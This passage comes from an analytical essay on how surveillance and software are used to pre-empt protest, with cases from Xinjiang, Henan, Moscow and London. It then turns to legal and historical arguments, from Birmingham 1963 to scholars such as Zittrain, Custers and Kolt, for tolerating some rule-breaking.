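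Police later used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use to connect to it. Officials used the app to record details from blood type to "religious atmosphere", and the platform tracked people through their phones, cars and identity cards. It collected data on 36 types of people, including those who did not "socialize with neighbors".

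The app told a nearby official to investigate when someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, when someone stayed abroad too long, or when the platform lost track of a phone. Officials then visited, asked questions, searched phones for any of 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, such as WhatsApp, and decided whether the police should take the case further. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that investigators found the detentions were based on simple rules, not machine learning. Kang describes one set of rules, which scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

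A leaked internal bulletin of the regional Communist Party committee shows the scale. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons". By the end of that week officials had reported these outcomes:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the detention camps) | 15,683 |
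| Criminal detention | 706 |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 |
| Not stated | 419 |

Officials detained two thirds of the people the platform had flagged, and nearly nine in ten of those they could deal with. Unlike Chicago's commanders, these officials had clear orders. The bulletin required them to treat names that were hard to check as greater risks, and to keep looking. Some of the flagged people had moved away, some were dead, and some were public employees or students, whom local officials found hard to handle.

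Another leak, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people held in Aksu prefecture, gives the reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses it. One woman, whom the group calls Ms. T, was detained for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, recorded in the spreadsheet to the second. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached Ms. T's sister. Other entries list reasons such as studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, or being young.

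Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 200 of the detentions. Roughly 160 of those detained were related to someone under suspicion. The other 40 or so were accused of downloading or sharing forbidden material themselves. The spreadsheet records no accusation that anyone in this group committed or planned violence.

An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that when superiors set arrest quotas, officers detained drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours and labelled them extremists. Later, when the checks became exhausting, officers asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and recorded that all was well. The software had sharply increased the number of names flagged, but each person's treatment still depended on how frightened or tired the local officials were.

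Xinjiang's government says it uses the technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. Xinjiang has suffered serious violence, including a bombing at a railway station in 2014, but the lists do not support the claim of precise targeting. China's government called the leaked bulletin and related documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them. Human Rights Watch found that Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names in the Aksu spreadsheet as those of close relatives, and that two identity numbers matched an official court blacklist.

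Xinjiang shows how mass detention affects the risks of dissent, but it is weak evidence of how software stops a planned march, because hardly any of the recorded reasons involve protest. Kang reports that the authorities sent around a million people to camps and prisons, about one Turkic Muslim in 13. If a phone call from a sister can lead to a camp, avoiding politics gives people less safety, so in theory they have less to lose by protesting. But they also become afraid to meet, travel or phone one another, which they would have to do to organise anything. After his release from detention, one man set off an alarm by walking into a shopping centre, and the police advised him to stay away from public places.

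### Petitioners and bank depositors

Elsewhere in China, officials have used travel data to keep particular people from complaining in person. The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, say that local officials seized their land. Kang reports that their train tickets, hotel bookings, messages and calls go to the government, and that more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing 20 times in recent years, and masked men have grabbed them each time, often before they set out. Kang's investigation draws on leaked company files and more than 100 interviews. The Yangs' story is consistent with the ticket alerts that Xu described in the Golden Shield project.

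Stopping the Yangs takes several men each time. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, stopped far more people with almost no effort by turning their health codes red. These people were travelling to the city to demand their savings, which rural banks in the province had frozen that spring. China was then using a phone app that gave everyone a coloured health code. A red code meant possible infection, and anyone who had one had to quarantine and could not use public transport or enter public buildings.

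China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* summarises the official investigation. Two senior officials decided to turn the depositors' codes red, and three others, including a manager at the city's data company, carried it out. This affected 1,317 people, of whom 446 had already arrived and scanned a code at a venue and 871 were not in the province. The China scholar Patricia Thornton writes that some depositors who came by train could not leave the station because their codes turned red when they scanned the one at the exit.

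All these codes were false as health data, but they probably identified likely protesters quite accurately, since someone who travels to a distant bank that has frozen their savings is likely to complain. The officials needed only a list of aggrieved customers, though China Daily does not explain how they got one.

The case also shows how software can remove the protection protesters get from their numbers. Five people with access to a database could have blocked 13,000 depositors about as easily as 1,317. The case is the clearest documented example of an authority making it nearly impossible to reach a protest, and nobody had to predict what any individual would do.

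The red codes did not stop the protests for long. Depositors complained online and to journalists, and the city's disciplinary authorities dismissed one official, demoted another and gave the other three formal demerits. In July depositors gathered anyway, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them, putting dozens in hospital. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that month that depositors' codes were still turning red. The South China Morning Post gave the same figures as the official statement, but both sets came from the same investigators, party officials who were investigating their own colleagues and described the episode as an abuse by five people.

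### Watching protests abroad

In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, whose users wrote in Chinese and kept Chinese office hours. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), they were using ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for what they called an "Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They described it as a tool for searching posts on sites such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

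This resembles EMBERS, the American system that forecast protests from public announcements, but the readers of these warnings might use them differently. OpenAI's evidence does not show what they did with them. OpenAI did not see the tool running, could not verify the descriptions, and does not report harm to any particular protester. Most of the evidence comes from sales material, whose writers had a reason to exaggerate.

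The code mostly specified a small version of Llama, a model anyone can download from Meta, as the program that would analyse the posts. If the tool exists, banning its makers from ChatGPT did not disable it.

Later in 2025 OpenAI banned a user with likely links to a Chinese government entity who had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people the police considered dangerous. If built, it would be pre-emption of the kind the Yangs describe, applied to a whole category of travellers.

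Harassment is better documented. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One tactic was to create accounts in the names of leading dissidents on Bluesky, a social network, before the dissidents could establish themselves there. OpenAI's investigators found five Bluesky accounts posing as one dissident, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. Such impersonation makes organising harder because supporters can't tell which account to follow.

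OpenAI could match only some of the claims to online activity, and some of that activity reached few people. Videos from a campaign against a Japanese politician had fewer than ten views each. The user's reports were also written for superiors, who presumably wanted to hear that the operations had succeeded.

### Protests that prevention did not stop

A few months after the Henan depositors' codes turned red, protests broke out in several Chinese cities under the same health-code system. In October 2022, banners criticising surveillance and the country's "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The next month, people angry at lockdowns gathered holding blank sheets of paper, which left censors no forbidden words to remove. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, a surveillance system designed to identify individuals worked poorly against a crowd with a shared grievance.

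The contrast with Henan suggests why. In Zhengzhou officials had a list of the people likely to come. In November the potential protesters were nearly everyone living under lockdown, and police could not tell in advance who would go outside. Identification still helped the authorities detain or pressure some participants afterwards, even as the government lifted the restrictions and so gave the protesters much of what they wanted.

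After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras that used AI to look for women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair. Many women continued to appear in public with their hair uncovered. In January 2026 millions of people took to the streets in all 31 provinces, in what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The state suppressed the protests with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias.

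Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote in April 2026 that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", but cited no source. A government that has just killed large numbers of protesters has a strong reason to hide how many, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Even a small fraction of thirty thousand would far exceed the toll in Harare in 2018.

The paper treats Iran as proof that surveillance could not deliver control. Iran is a weak test of that claim, because cameras that look for uncovered hair were not built to find the organisers of an uprising, and nobody knows how large the protests would have been without them. The killings do show that a government with plenty of surveillance may still be able and willing to shoot protesters. In Guatemala, police turned to violence where an earthquake had damaged their ability to watch new movements. Judging by Iran, governments can also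 turn to violence where the cameras are working but too many people have stopped fearing them.

### Watch lists and cameras in democracies

London's Metropolitan Police planned to start using permanent live facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street, a crowded shopping street, in December 2026. *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the daily surveillance news digest Crow's Nest, reports that the cameras would compare passing faces with a list of wanted suspects. Human rights groups have criticised the plan.

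Police argue that they need such tools for ordinary police work. AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology". The argument has some force, because software can check every passer-by against a list of thousands of faces that no officer could remember. If everyone on the list is already wanted for an offence, the cameras help police find suspects after a crime, and other passers-by lose some privacy but should not otherwise notice.

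Whether police can use these systems against protesters depends on who is on the watch list. Moscow's metro cameras also compared faces with a watch list, and officials turned them against protesters by adding people with old protest fines, which required no new technology. In Britain, 13 police forces use facial recognition vans, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that a patchwork of recommendations governs them in place of a specific law. Auditors from the University of Essex noted that operators had wide freedom to decide what counted as proportionate use. In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police also scheduled live facial recognition for a football match between Chelsea and Tottenham. Onlookers could not have told whether officers there were looking for wanted robbers or for people they expected to cause trouble that afternoon.

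French police have used facial recognition on footage from 80,000 cameras and images from social media to identify rioters, according to two headlines in Crow's Nest. As in Moscow in 2021, police acted after the offence. The purpose differs in principle from Moscow's, since rioting is a crime in any country and marching peacefully is not. But footage of a riot also shows bystanders and peaceful marchers, and a search for stone-throwers can identify them too. People who expect that police can name everyone near a riot may avoid any march that could turn into one, so even lawful identification can deter peaceful protest.

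In Orange County, California, a fusion centre (an office where police forces and other agencies share intelligence) told officers to watch for suspicious behaviour by opponents of Flock Safety's cameras when they spoke at city council meetings. The cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 American cities. Speaking against them at a meeting is lawful, so the warning concerned what critics might do. Police would presumably argue that some opponents might damage the cameras, but a warning about everyone who opposes them casts suspicion on hundreds of people who only want to speak.

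If the warning was meant to discourage opponents, it does not seem to have worked. The same issue of Crow's Nest reported that the council in Delavan, Wisconsin, had cancelled its Flock contract and removed nine cameras, and that Poughkeepsie, Appleton and Mill Valley had also voted against the readers or switched them off. Opponents can sometimes win in a democracy because a council can vote to remove the equipment, an option that residents of Xinjiang do not have.

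The US Department of Homeland Security has raised similar fears because its officers work in cities where people protest against them and film them making arrests, and its immigration agents already use the face-scanning app that Karpa mentioned. In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the department's deportation agency, could target activists. This warning concerns what the agency could do, so it is weaker evidence than Moscow's court papers or the Henan investigation, which record what officials did. Customs and Border Protection, also part of the department, has searched the devices of more than 36,000 noncitizens entering the country, but that total does not show whether any search was related to protest.

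### What case evidence leaves out

People usually hear about pre-emptive enforcement because something went wrong. The Henan case became public because depositors compared their phones and complained, and the Aksu spreadsheet because somebody risked sending it abroad. If a warning visit works and the person tells nobody, there is no court file, photograph or news story. Known cases therefore overrepresent clumsy efforts, failures, and people brave enough to talk, such as Pinchuk, who was living in Seattle by then.

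The people who collect cases also select them. OVD-Info gives legal help to people whom the police have traced by facial recognition, so it hears mainly from those willing to fight their cases. Human rights groups look for innocent victims and have found plenty, but they have less reason to look for cases in which the cameras identified a murderer. Police emphasise successes such as the arrests Rowley can point to, while the shopper who stays away from a demonstration because of the cameras does not appear in any police statistic. Anastasopoulos and Lian study uprisings, which are by definition cases that surveillance failed to prevent.

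Case evidence can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but not how often prevention succeeds, and a change in the number of cases can be misleading. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that arrests at protests fell to a third of their 2024 level, while the average sentence in political cases was eight years, up from six in 2021. It adds that the authorities are concealing more information than before. The fall in arrests could mean that police had become gentler, that people were too afraid to come out, or that police were stopping them at the ticket gate before they reached a protest.

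Moscow's transport department presumably has the Sfera watch lists and could count how many alerts were mistakes, how many led to a detention, and how many of the people detained had planned anything. When detainees asked a court to order an explanation of the legal status of the people on the lists, the department refused, saying the answer might reveal how the system works.

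## Legal and historical arguments for tolerating some rule-breaking

Many of the people police stopped in Moscow, Zhengzhou and Xinjiang had broken no law. Separately, several lawyers and technologists argue that a society that punished or prevented every breach of the law would find it harder to learn which of its laws are wrong. Marching without a permit is an offence in many places, and until recently so were private acts that most people there now think are none of the state's business.

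According to legal and historical arguments for tolerating some rule-breaking, it can serve four purposes. A breach can show by example that a banned act is harmless, give a court a case to decide, put pressure on a majority that would rather not think about the matter, and ease grievances by making a bad rule bearable. Preventing every breach would undermine nearly all of these purposes, while punishing every breach afterward would leave some almost intact.

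### Showing that a banned act is harmless

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), the computer security writer Schneier and the legal scholar Penney describe how same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana went, over several decades, from being immoral and illegal, to moral but still illegal, to both moral and legal. They write that the middle stage needed a counterculture that could experiment and show everyone else that morality could change. They think AI systems able to notice every breach and fine people on the spot would chill such experiments and make social progress impossible.

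Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, approvingly quotes an essay that makes the same point with examples from three US states. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Washington and Colorado had just legalised marijuana for personal use. The essay questions how voters could have decided that marijuana should be legal if perfect enforcement since the 1850s had meant that nobody had ever used it.

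According to this argument, some people break a rule, nothing terrible happens, and their friends and relatives notice. Opinion then shifts until legislators can change the law without losing votes. Rule-breaking that stays completely secret therefore cannot change opinion in this way.

If the state punishes every breach of a ban, the act still takes place, but the public gets less evidence about whether it is harmful. Someone jailed after a first joint never becomes the sixty-year-old accountant who has smoked at weekends for decades and whose example changes minds. A small fine would leave more evidence, because some people would keep paying it and their neighbours could see how they got on. If the state prevents the act, opponents of the ban have no examples with which to answer predictions of disaster.

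The law professor Jonathan Zittrain gives less morally charged examples in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008). Film and television companies at first opposed the video recorder, which later earned them a great deal of money from rentals. Zittrain also borrows the term "tolerated uses" from another law professor, Tim Wu, for infringements that a copyright owner could stop but lets pass while deciding whether to object. Under American law, a site such as YouTube must take down an infringing clip when the owner complains, but does not have to search for clips itself. A company whose staff disagree about whether clips are theft or free advertising can therefore wait and see. A filter that blocked every clip at upload would take that choice away from copyright owners, the people the rule protects.

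Custers makes a general argument for tolerating some rule-breaking, using an analogy from evolutionary biology. Species with more genetic variation are better at surviving when conditions change. For a legal system, survival means keeping public support. Breaches, lenient officers and judges with discretion supply the variation, and legislators and courts select from it. Custers gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s. Denmark, Ireland, Canada and others have since repealed theirs.

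Custers does not claim that breaches are usually good. Most mutations do not help a species, and evolution favours whatever fits its surroundings, which need not be an improvement. But the blasphemy example supports less than the analogy suggests. Prosecutors probably stopped enforcing those laws because they and the public no longer believed in them, in which case the moral change led to the tolerance rather than the reverse. Mutations are also random, whereas people mostly break the rules that inconvenience them, so frequent breaches are poor evidence that a rule is unjust.

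### Giving a court a case to decide

In the spring of 1963, black ministers in Birmingham, Alabama, were organising marches against racial segregation. A city ordinance made it an offence to join a parade without a permit. The three-man city commission could refuse a permit whenever it judged that welfare, decency, morals or even convenience required a refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) describes most of what followed.

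| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1963 | Lola Hendricks asks the police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, for a permit. Connor refuses and threatens her with jail. |
| 5 April | Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the ministers, asks again by telegram. Connor replies that only the full commission can grant a permit. |
| 10 April, 9 p.m. | At the city's request, a state judge issues an injunction against 139 people and two organisations without hearing from them. |
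| 12 April, Good Friday | About 50 people march. Police arrest most of them within a few blocks. |
| 14 April, Easter Sunday | A second march takes place. |
| 15 April | The ministers ask the judge to lift the injunction, and the city asks the judge to punish them for disobeying it. |
| 12 June 1967 | The Supreme Court upholds the punishment for disobeying the injunction. |
| 10 March 1969 | The Supreme Court overturns Shuttlesworth's conviction under the ordinance. |

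An injunction is a court order that forbids particular people to do something, and anyone who disobeys it can be jailed for contempt of court. In this case, city officials expected a march and obtained an injunction against it two days beforehand, which was pre-emptive enforcement by court order.

The judge gave eight ministers, including Martin Luther King, five days in jail and a $50 fine each. The Supreme Court upheld these penalties by five votes to four, as the encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham* records. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that both the ordinance and the injunction raised serious constitutional questions. But he held that people must obey a court's order until a court sets it aside, because nobody can be the judge in their own case. The ministers had two days to ask the judge to lift the injunction and did not. Stewart left room for exceptions,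 such as when an order was "transparently invalid" or a court had delayed an earlier challenge.

Less than two years later, the Court overturned Shuttlesworth's conviction for the same Good Friday march, and Stewart again wrote the opinion. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, the ordinance was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it takes place. According to Constitutional Law Reporter (2019), the resulting rule is that people may ignore a city's licence requirement for free expression in public places and exercise their rights if the requirement lacks "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

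So a marcher could win in court after defying an unconstitutional ordinance, but not after defying a court order that repeated it. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting in the 1967 case, wrote that the only apparent reason for the injunction was to let the city punish the ministers for contempt and so protect the ordinance from challenge.

Guaranteed punishment does little harm to rule-breaking as a way of challenging a law in court, and may even help, because an arrest provides a defendant. Warren pointed out that in some earlier cases the courts had required people to break a statute before they could challenge it. But the defendant needs a fair chance to answer the charge, and automation can take that away. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes American drivers who struggled to get access to the software in the breath-testing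 machines used as evidence against them. Courts ordered its release in only a few cases, usually after years of litigation. If a system had both interpreted the rule and detected the breach, the defendant would have more to examine and probably less access to it.

If the state prevents people from breaking a law, there is no defendant to challenge that law in court. People can still sue in advance, as the majority in *Walker* thought the ministers should have done. Justice William Douglas answered that by the time the courts have ruled, the occasion for the protest "will have become history". The ministers had chosen Good Friday and Easter because of what those days meant. Warren recalled the orders that American judges had once issued against strikes. A higher court might later lift an order, but the strike had usually collapsed by then.

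The majority's confidence in the Alabama courts proved misplaced. As evidence that they would have listened, Stewart noted that a state appeal court had struck down Shuttlesworth's conviction under the ordinance. The state's supreme court then upheld the conviction, and the US Supreme Court did not overturn it until 1969, nearly six years after the march.

Software that blocks an act leaves people with even less to challenge than an injunction does. The Birmingham order had a judge's name on it, and the ministers could read it, announce at a press conference that they would disobey it, and appeal afterwards. The bank depositors whose health codes turned red in Henan received no order. Custers notes that when technology sets and enforces a rule, people often cannot tell who is responsible for it or where to complain.

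Zittrain makes a similar distinction between surveillance and prevention by design. A driver caught by a traffic camera can still go to court and explain, but a filter blocks people without a hearing, even when it is wrong. The American government once sponsored a service that helped Iranians get around their government's internet censorship but also blocked pornography. Its filter rejected any web address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov, a State Department site.

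In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) extends the worry to AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. Kolt argues that by detecting and penalising even minor breaches, such agents could end civil disobedience, which is public, conscientious law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. They could also obstruct law reform, because people trying to challenge a law by legal means might be penalised before they could make their case. Kolt does not explain how this would happen, but something like it happened in Birmingham, where the contempt hearing never considered whether the ordinance was valid. The city needed a judge who was available at nine in the evening to issue its order, whereas AI agents could send a separate order to every likely marcher within seconds.

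### Putting pressure on a majority

The Birmingham marchers expected to go to jail, and on the nights after the first march, organisers called for volunteers to do the same. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, written while in custody for the Good Friday march, King argued that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and be willing to accept the penalty. He also argued that direct action creates a tension that forces a community to face an issue it has refused to negotiate. The philosopher John Rawls took a similar view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and argued that people who accept the legal consequences show that they are sincere and still respect the law.

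If civil disobedience has to be open, detecting it takes nothing away, which is a good objection to the claim that perfect detection would end it. One of the ministers told the police the time and route of the Good Friday march in advance, so cameras would have added nothing. Guaranteed punishment might even help, since the sight of ministers going to jail was part of the message.

But the objection applies only to people who were ready to go to jail. About 50 people marched on Good Friday while 1,000 to 1,500 others stood by, clapping and shouting, and some of them followed the march into the street. On Easter Sunday, 300 or 400 onlookers joined in behind about 50 marchers. Police could not have arrested them all, but many might have stayed at home if a camera could have identified and fined each of them. A movement needs sympathisers as well as volunteers for jail, and they still depend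 on safety in numbers.

The size and visibility of the penalty also matter. A committed person can decide to accept five days in jail and a $50 fine. The seven years that Bhekimpilo Mbedzi faces in Zimbabwe for a Facebook video are much harder to accept. A fine that software deducts from a bank account puts little pressure on anyone, because the public never sees a trial or a jail. Certain punishment therefore still creates that pressure only if it is public and mild enough for some people to accept.

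Preventing a protest removes nearly all of its ability to persuade the majority. A marcher who is stopped at the station has no penalty to accept, and the majority sees no protest. People may still hear about the prevention itself, as they did in Henan, but a government that can stop people without their noticing would avoid even that.

Rawls was writing about a nearly just society, where dissenters can appeal to the majority's sense of justice. The ministers did not think Alabama was such a place. They said in their statement that they had obeyed federal injunctions in the past, but that officials in the Deep South would use the courts to preserve segregation. They hoped the rest of the country would listen. Dissidents in Xinjiang have no comparable national audience, and few people would think it wrong of them to hide their actions. Perfect detection is a serious loss for people who must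 hide.

### Absorbing grievances

Loose enforcement also lets people live with rules they dislike. Zittrain cites the legal historian William Stuntz, who argued that American judges in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries strengthened protections against searches partly to limit unpopular laws, at first those against heresy and sedition. The added privacy made such laws harder to enforce without anyone having to repeal them.

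Custers makes the same point about everyday offences. The Netherlands recorded 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020, and many people cannot comply with every rule all the time. Loose enforcement also leaves room for good excuses. A court can cancel a speeding fine for a man who was driving to hospital with his wife in labour, but it cannot help him if his car will not go above the limit. Prevention therefore spares people the fines that strict punishment would bring for minor offences, but it removes the exceptions that some of them could have won by contesting a fine.

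This fourth function works against the others, because people who can ignore a bad rule have less reason to fight it. A reader named Brian raised this objection in a comment on Schneier's 2013 post. He wrote that many American speed limits are absurdly low, but drivers put up with them because they can usually ignore them. He argued that a ticket for every offence would create a much bigger push for sensible limits.

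Several legal scholars agree that strict enforcement can speed up repeal, and *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016) quotes some of them. Eugene Volokh argues that if traffic cameras catch large numbers of citizens and the limit makes everyone drive too slowly, "City Hall will react". Jane Bambauer argues that legislators will revisit an irrational law once a senator's daughter is as likely to be caught as anyone else. The United States quickly dropped its requirement that cars not start for unbelted occupants, which fits this theory.

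Re tests the theory with a story about the Watcher, a machine that reports the culprit in almost every crime and publishes the results within 72 hours. The machine's designer expects it to lead to the repeal of harsh drug laws, and Re uses the story to explain why it does not.

1. The machine reports far more offenders than the courts and prisons can handle, and many people protest that the laws are too harsh.
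2. The public now knows the offenders' names. Because of the stigma, they cannot campaign effectively for a change in the law, and the rich and well connected seek mercy for themselves instead.
3. Employers and parents find that they like knowing who uses drugs, and the daily lists of offenders alarm voters.
4. Many offenders stop, now that the machine always identifies them. Police can afford to pursue a larger share of those who remain, and the campaign for reform runs out of steam.

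Re's story is fiction and cannot show what would really happen, but it suggests that strict enforcement leads to repeal if the offenders are numerous, respectable and willing to complain in public, a condition Volokh and Bambauer take for granted. Drivers meet this condition, but the drug users in Re's story do not. Protesters usually do not either, since they are often a minority and are protesting against the government that would have to change the rule.

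Another reader of Schneier's post gave the real example of segregation in the American South, where the authorities enforced the laws thoroughly and few black people dared to break them until an organised movement did so in large numbers. Decades of strict enforcement did not bring repeal, partly because most of the people who suffered under the laws could not vote. But the same history counts against Schneier and Penney's argument, because the movement grew and won without a long period in which the authorities tolerated breaches.

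Strict enforcement can also turn people against the enforcement tool rather than the rule. In 2018 the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic enforcement cameras. Custers reports that supporters argued drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence, but they did not propose to make speeding legal.

### Who benefits from loose enforcement

Officials decide whom to let off, and they do not treat everyone alike. The Birmingham ministers offered to prove that the city clerk had routinely issued parade permits to every other group at the request of the traffic bureau. Only their group had to apply to the full commission. In Re's story, the designer says that most American drug laws would not have lasted a week if police had enforced them against the children of prosecutors and chief executives. Tolerance helps keep such a law in place if it protects a senator's daughter who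 smokes but not a teenager who smokes on a street corner.

Automated enforcement could be fairer than enforcement by people. A 2010 post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society names Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng as scholars who support building rules into technology because they consider it less discriminatory or more effective. Zittrain accepts that a traffic camera gives no driver special treatment because of race, wealth or gender.

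Automated enforcement is fair only if the cameras cover everyone and nobody edits the watch list. In Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland, software trained on police records kept sending officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled. Kolt adds that whoever controls AI agents could tell them to enforce some laws and ignore others. A government could then enforce the law perfectly against its opponents while still tolerating rule-breaking by its friends, as in Moscow, where officials chose which faces went on the metro's watch list.

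Loose enforcement also protects people who do serious harm. Many of the Watcher's supporters in Re's story have lost relatives to murder or terrorism, and others are victims of sexual assault. When someone suggests limiting the machine to one crime in every three, to keep some room for disobedience, the designer asks his audience to imagine explaining that lottery to the victims. At the press conference in Birmingham, one minister said that if the police couldn't handle the protesters, "the mob would". The ministers were fighting a system that tolerated mob violence.

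Courts had also applied the rule used against the ministers to segregationists. Stewart cited an earlier Alabama case against members of a white supremacist organisation who had disobeyed an injunction. He also cited John Kasper, who campaigned to drive black pupils out of a high school in Clinton, Tennessee, and told a crowd that the court order against him meant nothing. If people could defy any court order they sincerely thought unjust, Kasper could have defied his.

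The case for tolerance is therefore strongest for private acts between consenting adults and for marches that harm nobody, and weak for fraud and assault. Custers wants society to decide openly which rules people must always obey and which should never be perfectly enforced. Zittrain suggests not building prevention into technology when punishment afterwards deals with the harm well enough, as it does with most unlawful speech. Murder is a good candidate for prevention because a later trial does nothing for the victim.

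Protests that block roads are harder to judge by Zittrain's test. A roadblock may delay an ambulance, but most do no lasting harm, so under the test police should usually let the protest start and deal with the offence afterwards.

### How much the historical examples prove

Lawful reform often works without disobedience. Dutch laws last an average of five years before legislators amend them, according to Custers, and hardly anyone has to go to jail to get them changed. Zittrain reports the view that people who dislike a law should campaign to change it instead of celebrating how hard it is to enforce. France dropped its law against sodomy in 1791, long before most French people would have called same-sex relationships moral. Schneier and Penney describe the opposite order, in which acceptance comes before legality.

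States and countries can also learn from one another. One reader of Schneier's post replied that people curious about marijuana could try it in a state or country that allows it. Since Washington and Colorado changed their laws, other states can watch the results without their own residents having to break the law. Differences between jurisdictions thus provide some of the variation that Custers wants. Zittrain calls them the main backstop against perfectly enforced mistakes, since a book erased in one country may survive in another. Both benefits shrink as governments adopt the same rules or buy the same enforcement systems.

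Lawful reform also requires some access to power. Custers points out that in South Africa under apartheid and in the segregated United States, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules. In such places, people who suffer under a law often have to resist it before anyone will negotiate with them. The argument for tolerating breaches is therefore most convincing under these governments, which are also the least likely to accept it.

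Another problem with the claim about moral progress is that its supporters choose the examples. Schneier and Penney cite two changes that most of their readers probably welcome, but others could list cases where loose enforcement was the injustice. Police in many countries long treated violence between spouses as a private matter, and most people now regard stricter enforcement as progress. Kasper's supporters, too, broke the law to show that their cause was right. A fair test would take a large number of laws, chosen without knowing which ones later generations would reject, and check whether loosely enforced laws were repealed sooner than strictly enforced ones of the same kind. Schneier and Penney offer no such comparison, so their claim that social progress would become "impossible" goes well beyond their evidence.

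A more modest claim survives this criticism. As Re's designer observes, people do not know when they are making a mistake, so legislators cannot pick out the laws that will later look wrong and loosen only those. If that is so, some general slack in enforcement insures against mistakes. It also lets people get away with things that really are wrong, and nobody has measured either the benefit or the harm.

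### Leaving room on purpose

Custers does not want citizens to have a right to break the law, which he calls an oxymoron, since rules are pointless if people can choose which ones to follow. Any such right would have to belong to the officials who apply the rules, as a right not to enforce them. He proposes several ways to preserve it:

- Legislators should avoid writing too many rules, or rules that are too detailed.
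- Police officers and judges should have the power to depart from a rule when circumstances justify it.
- Officers should work on a "comply or explain" basis, in which they normally enforce the rule and have to give reasons when they do not. Software could record these exceptions, so that different officers treat similar cases alike.
- A human being should remain involved in automated enforcement.

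Birmingham is an awkward case for these proposals because Connor had plenty of discretion and used it to stop the marches. In 1969 the Supreme Court responded by requiring fixed standards in place of that discretion. Discretion and fixed standards are compatible if officials may overlook a breach after it has happened but must follow narrow, published standards before they prevent one. Under that rule, Connor would have had to justify refusing the marchers a permit when other groups got theirs.

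"Comply or explain" could also reduce the discretion it is meant to protect, because officers would have to enter their reasons in a database that their superiors can search. The proposal suits a country where the people reading the explanations want officers to be fair, but a government that wants them to be harsh could use the same records to identify lenient officers.

In Re's story, discretion is exercised in the courtroom. The Watcher establishes who did what, so trials become arguments about mercy. Juries refuse to convict when they think a penalty is cruel, and legislators reduce penalties to win back jurors' cooperation. This would keep courts and public trials working even if the state punished every breach, but it would not help if the state prevented breaches, because there would be nobody to put on trial.

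Zittrain argues that the number of people a state needs to enforce a rule is itself a protection. A citywide smoking ban works only if bar and restaurant owners go along with it, so their reluctance can show that the rule lacks support. Police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes leak their instructions. Smoke detectors wired to a central office would enforce the smoking ban without anyone's agreement, and each task that software takes over similarly removes someone who might have refused.

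Kolt expects that AI agents may eventually have discretion over which laws to enforce, and against whom. This discretion would not restore what Custers wants to protect, even if companies train the agents to decline some orders. Kolt notes that most agents are likely to be built on a handful of underlying models, so their decisions would be highly correlated. Police officers differ in how strict they are, so a marcher whom one officer would arrest might get past another, whereas copies of one model would probably all make the same decision.

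## Scenario arguments about permanent political control

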